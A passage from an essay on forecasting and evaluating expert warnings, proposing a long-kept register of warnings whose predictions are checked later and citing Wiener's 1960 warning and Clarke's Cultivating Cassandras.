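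The famous cases would be of little use. Anyone qualified to code a 1960 article about machines escaping their makers' control would probably recognise it as Wiener's and know what became of his argument. New warnings avoid this problem because coders cannot know their outcomes yet. Researchers could start with the two undecided concerns, publishing their definitions and predictions now and checking the predictions at the end of 2028.

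Somebody would have to keep the register for years. In *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke proposed a small group of officials from every US cabinet agency to look out for important warnings, and such a group could also record the ones it rejected. But Clarke wanted the group because he believed governments were failing to act on the advice of experts "who are very likely to be right". A register that included forgotten warnings would help to show how often such experts are right.
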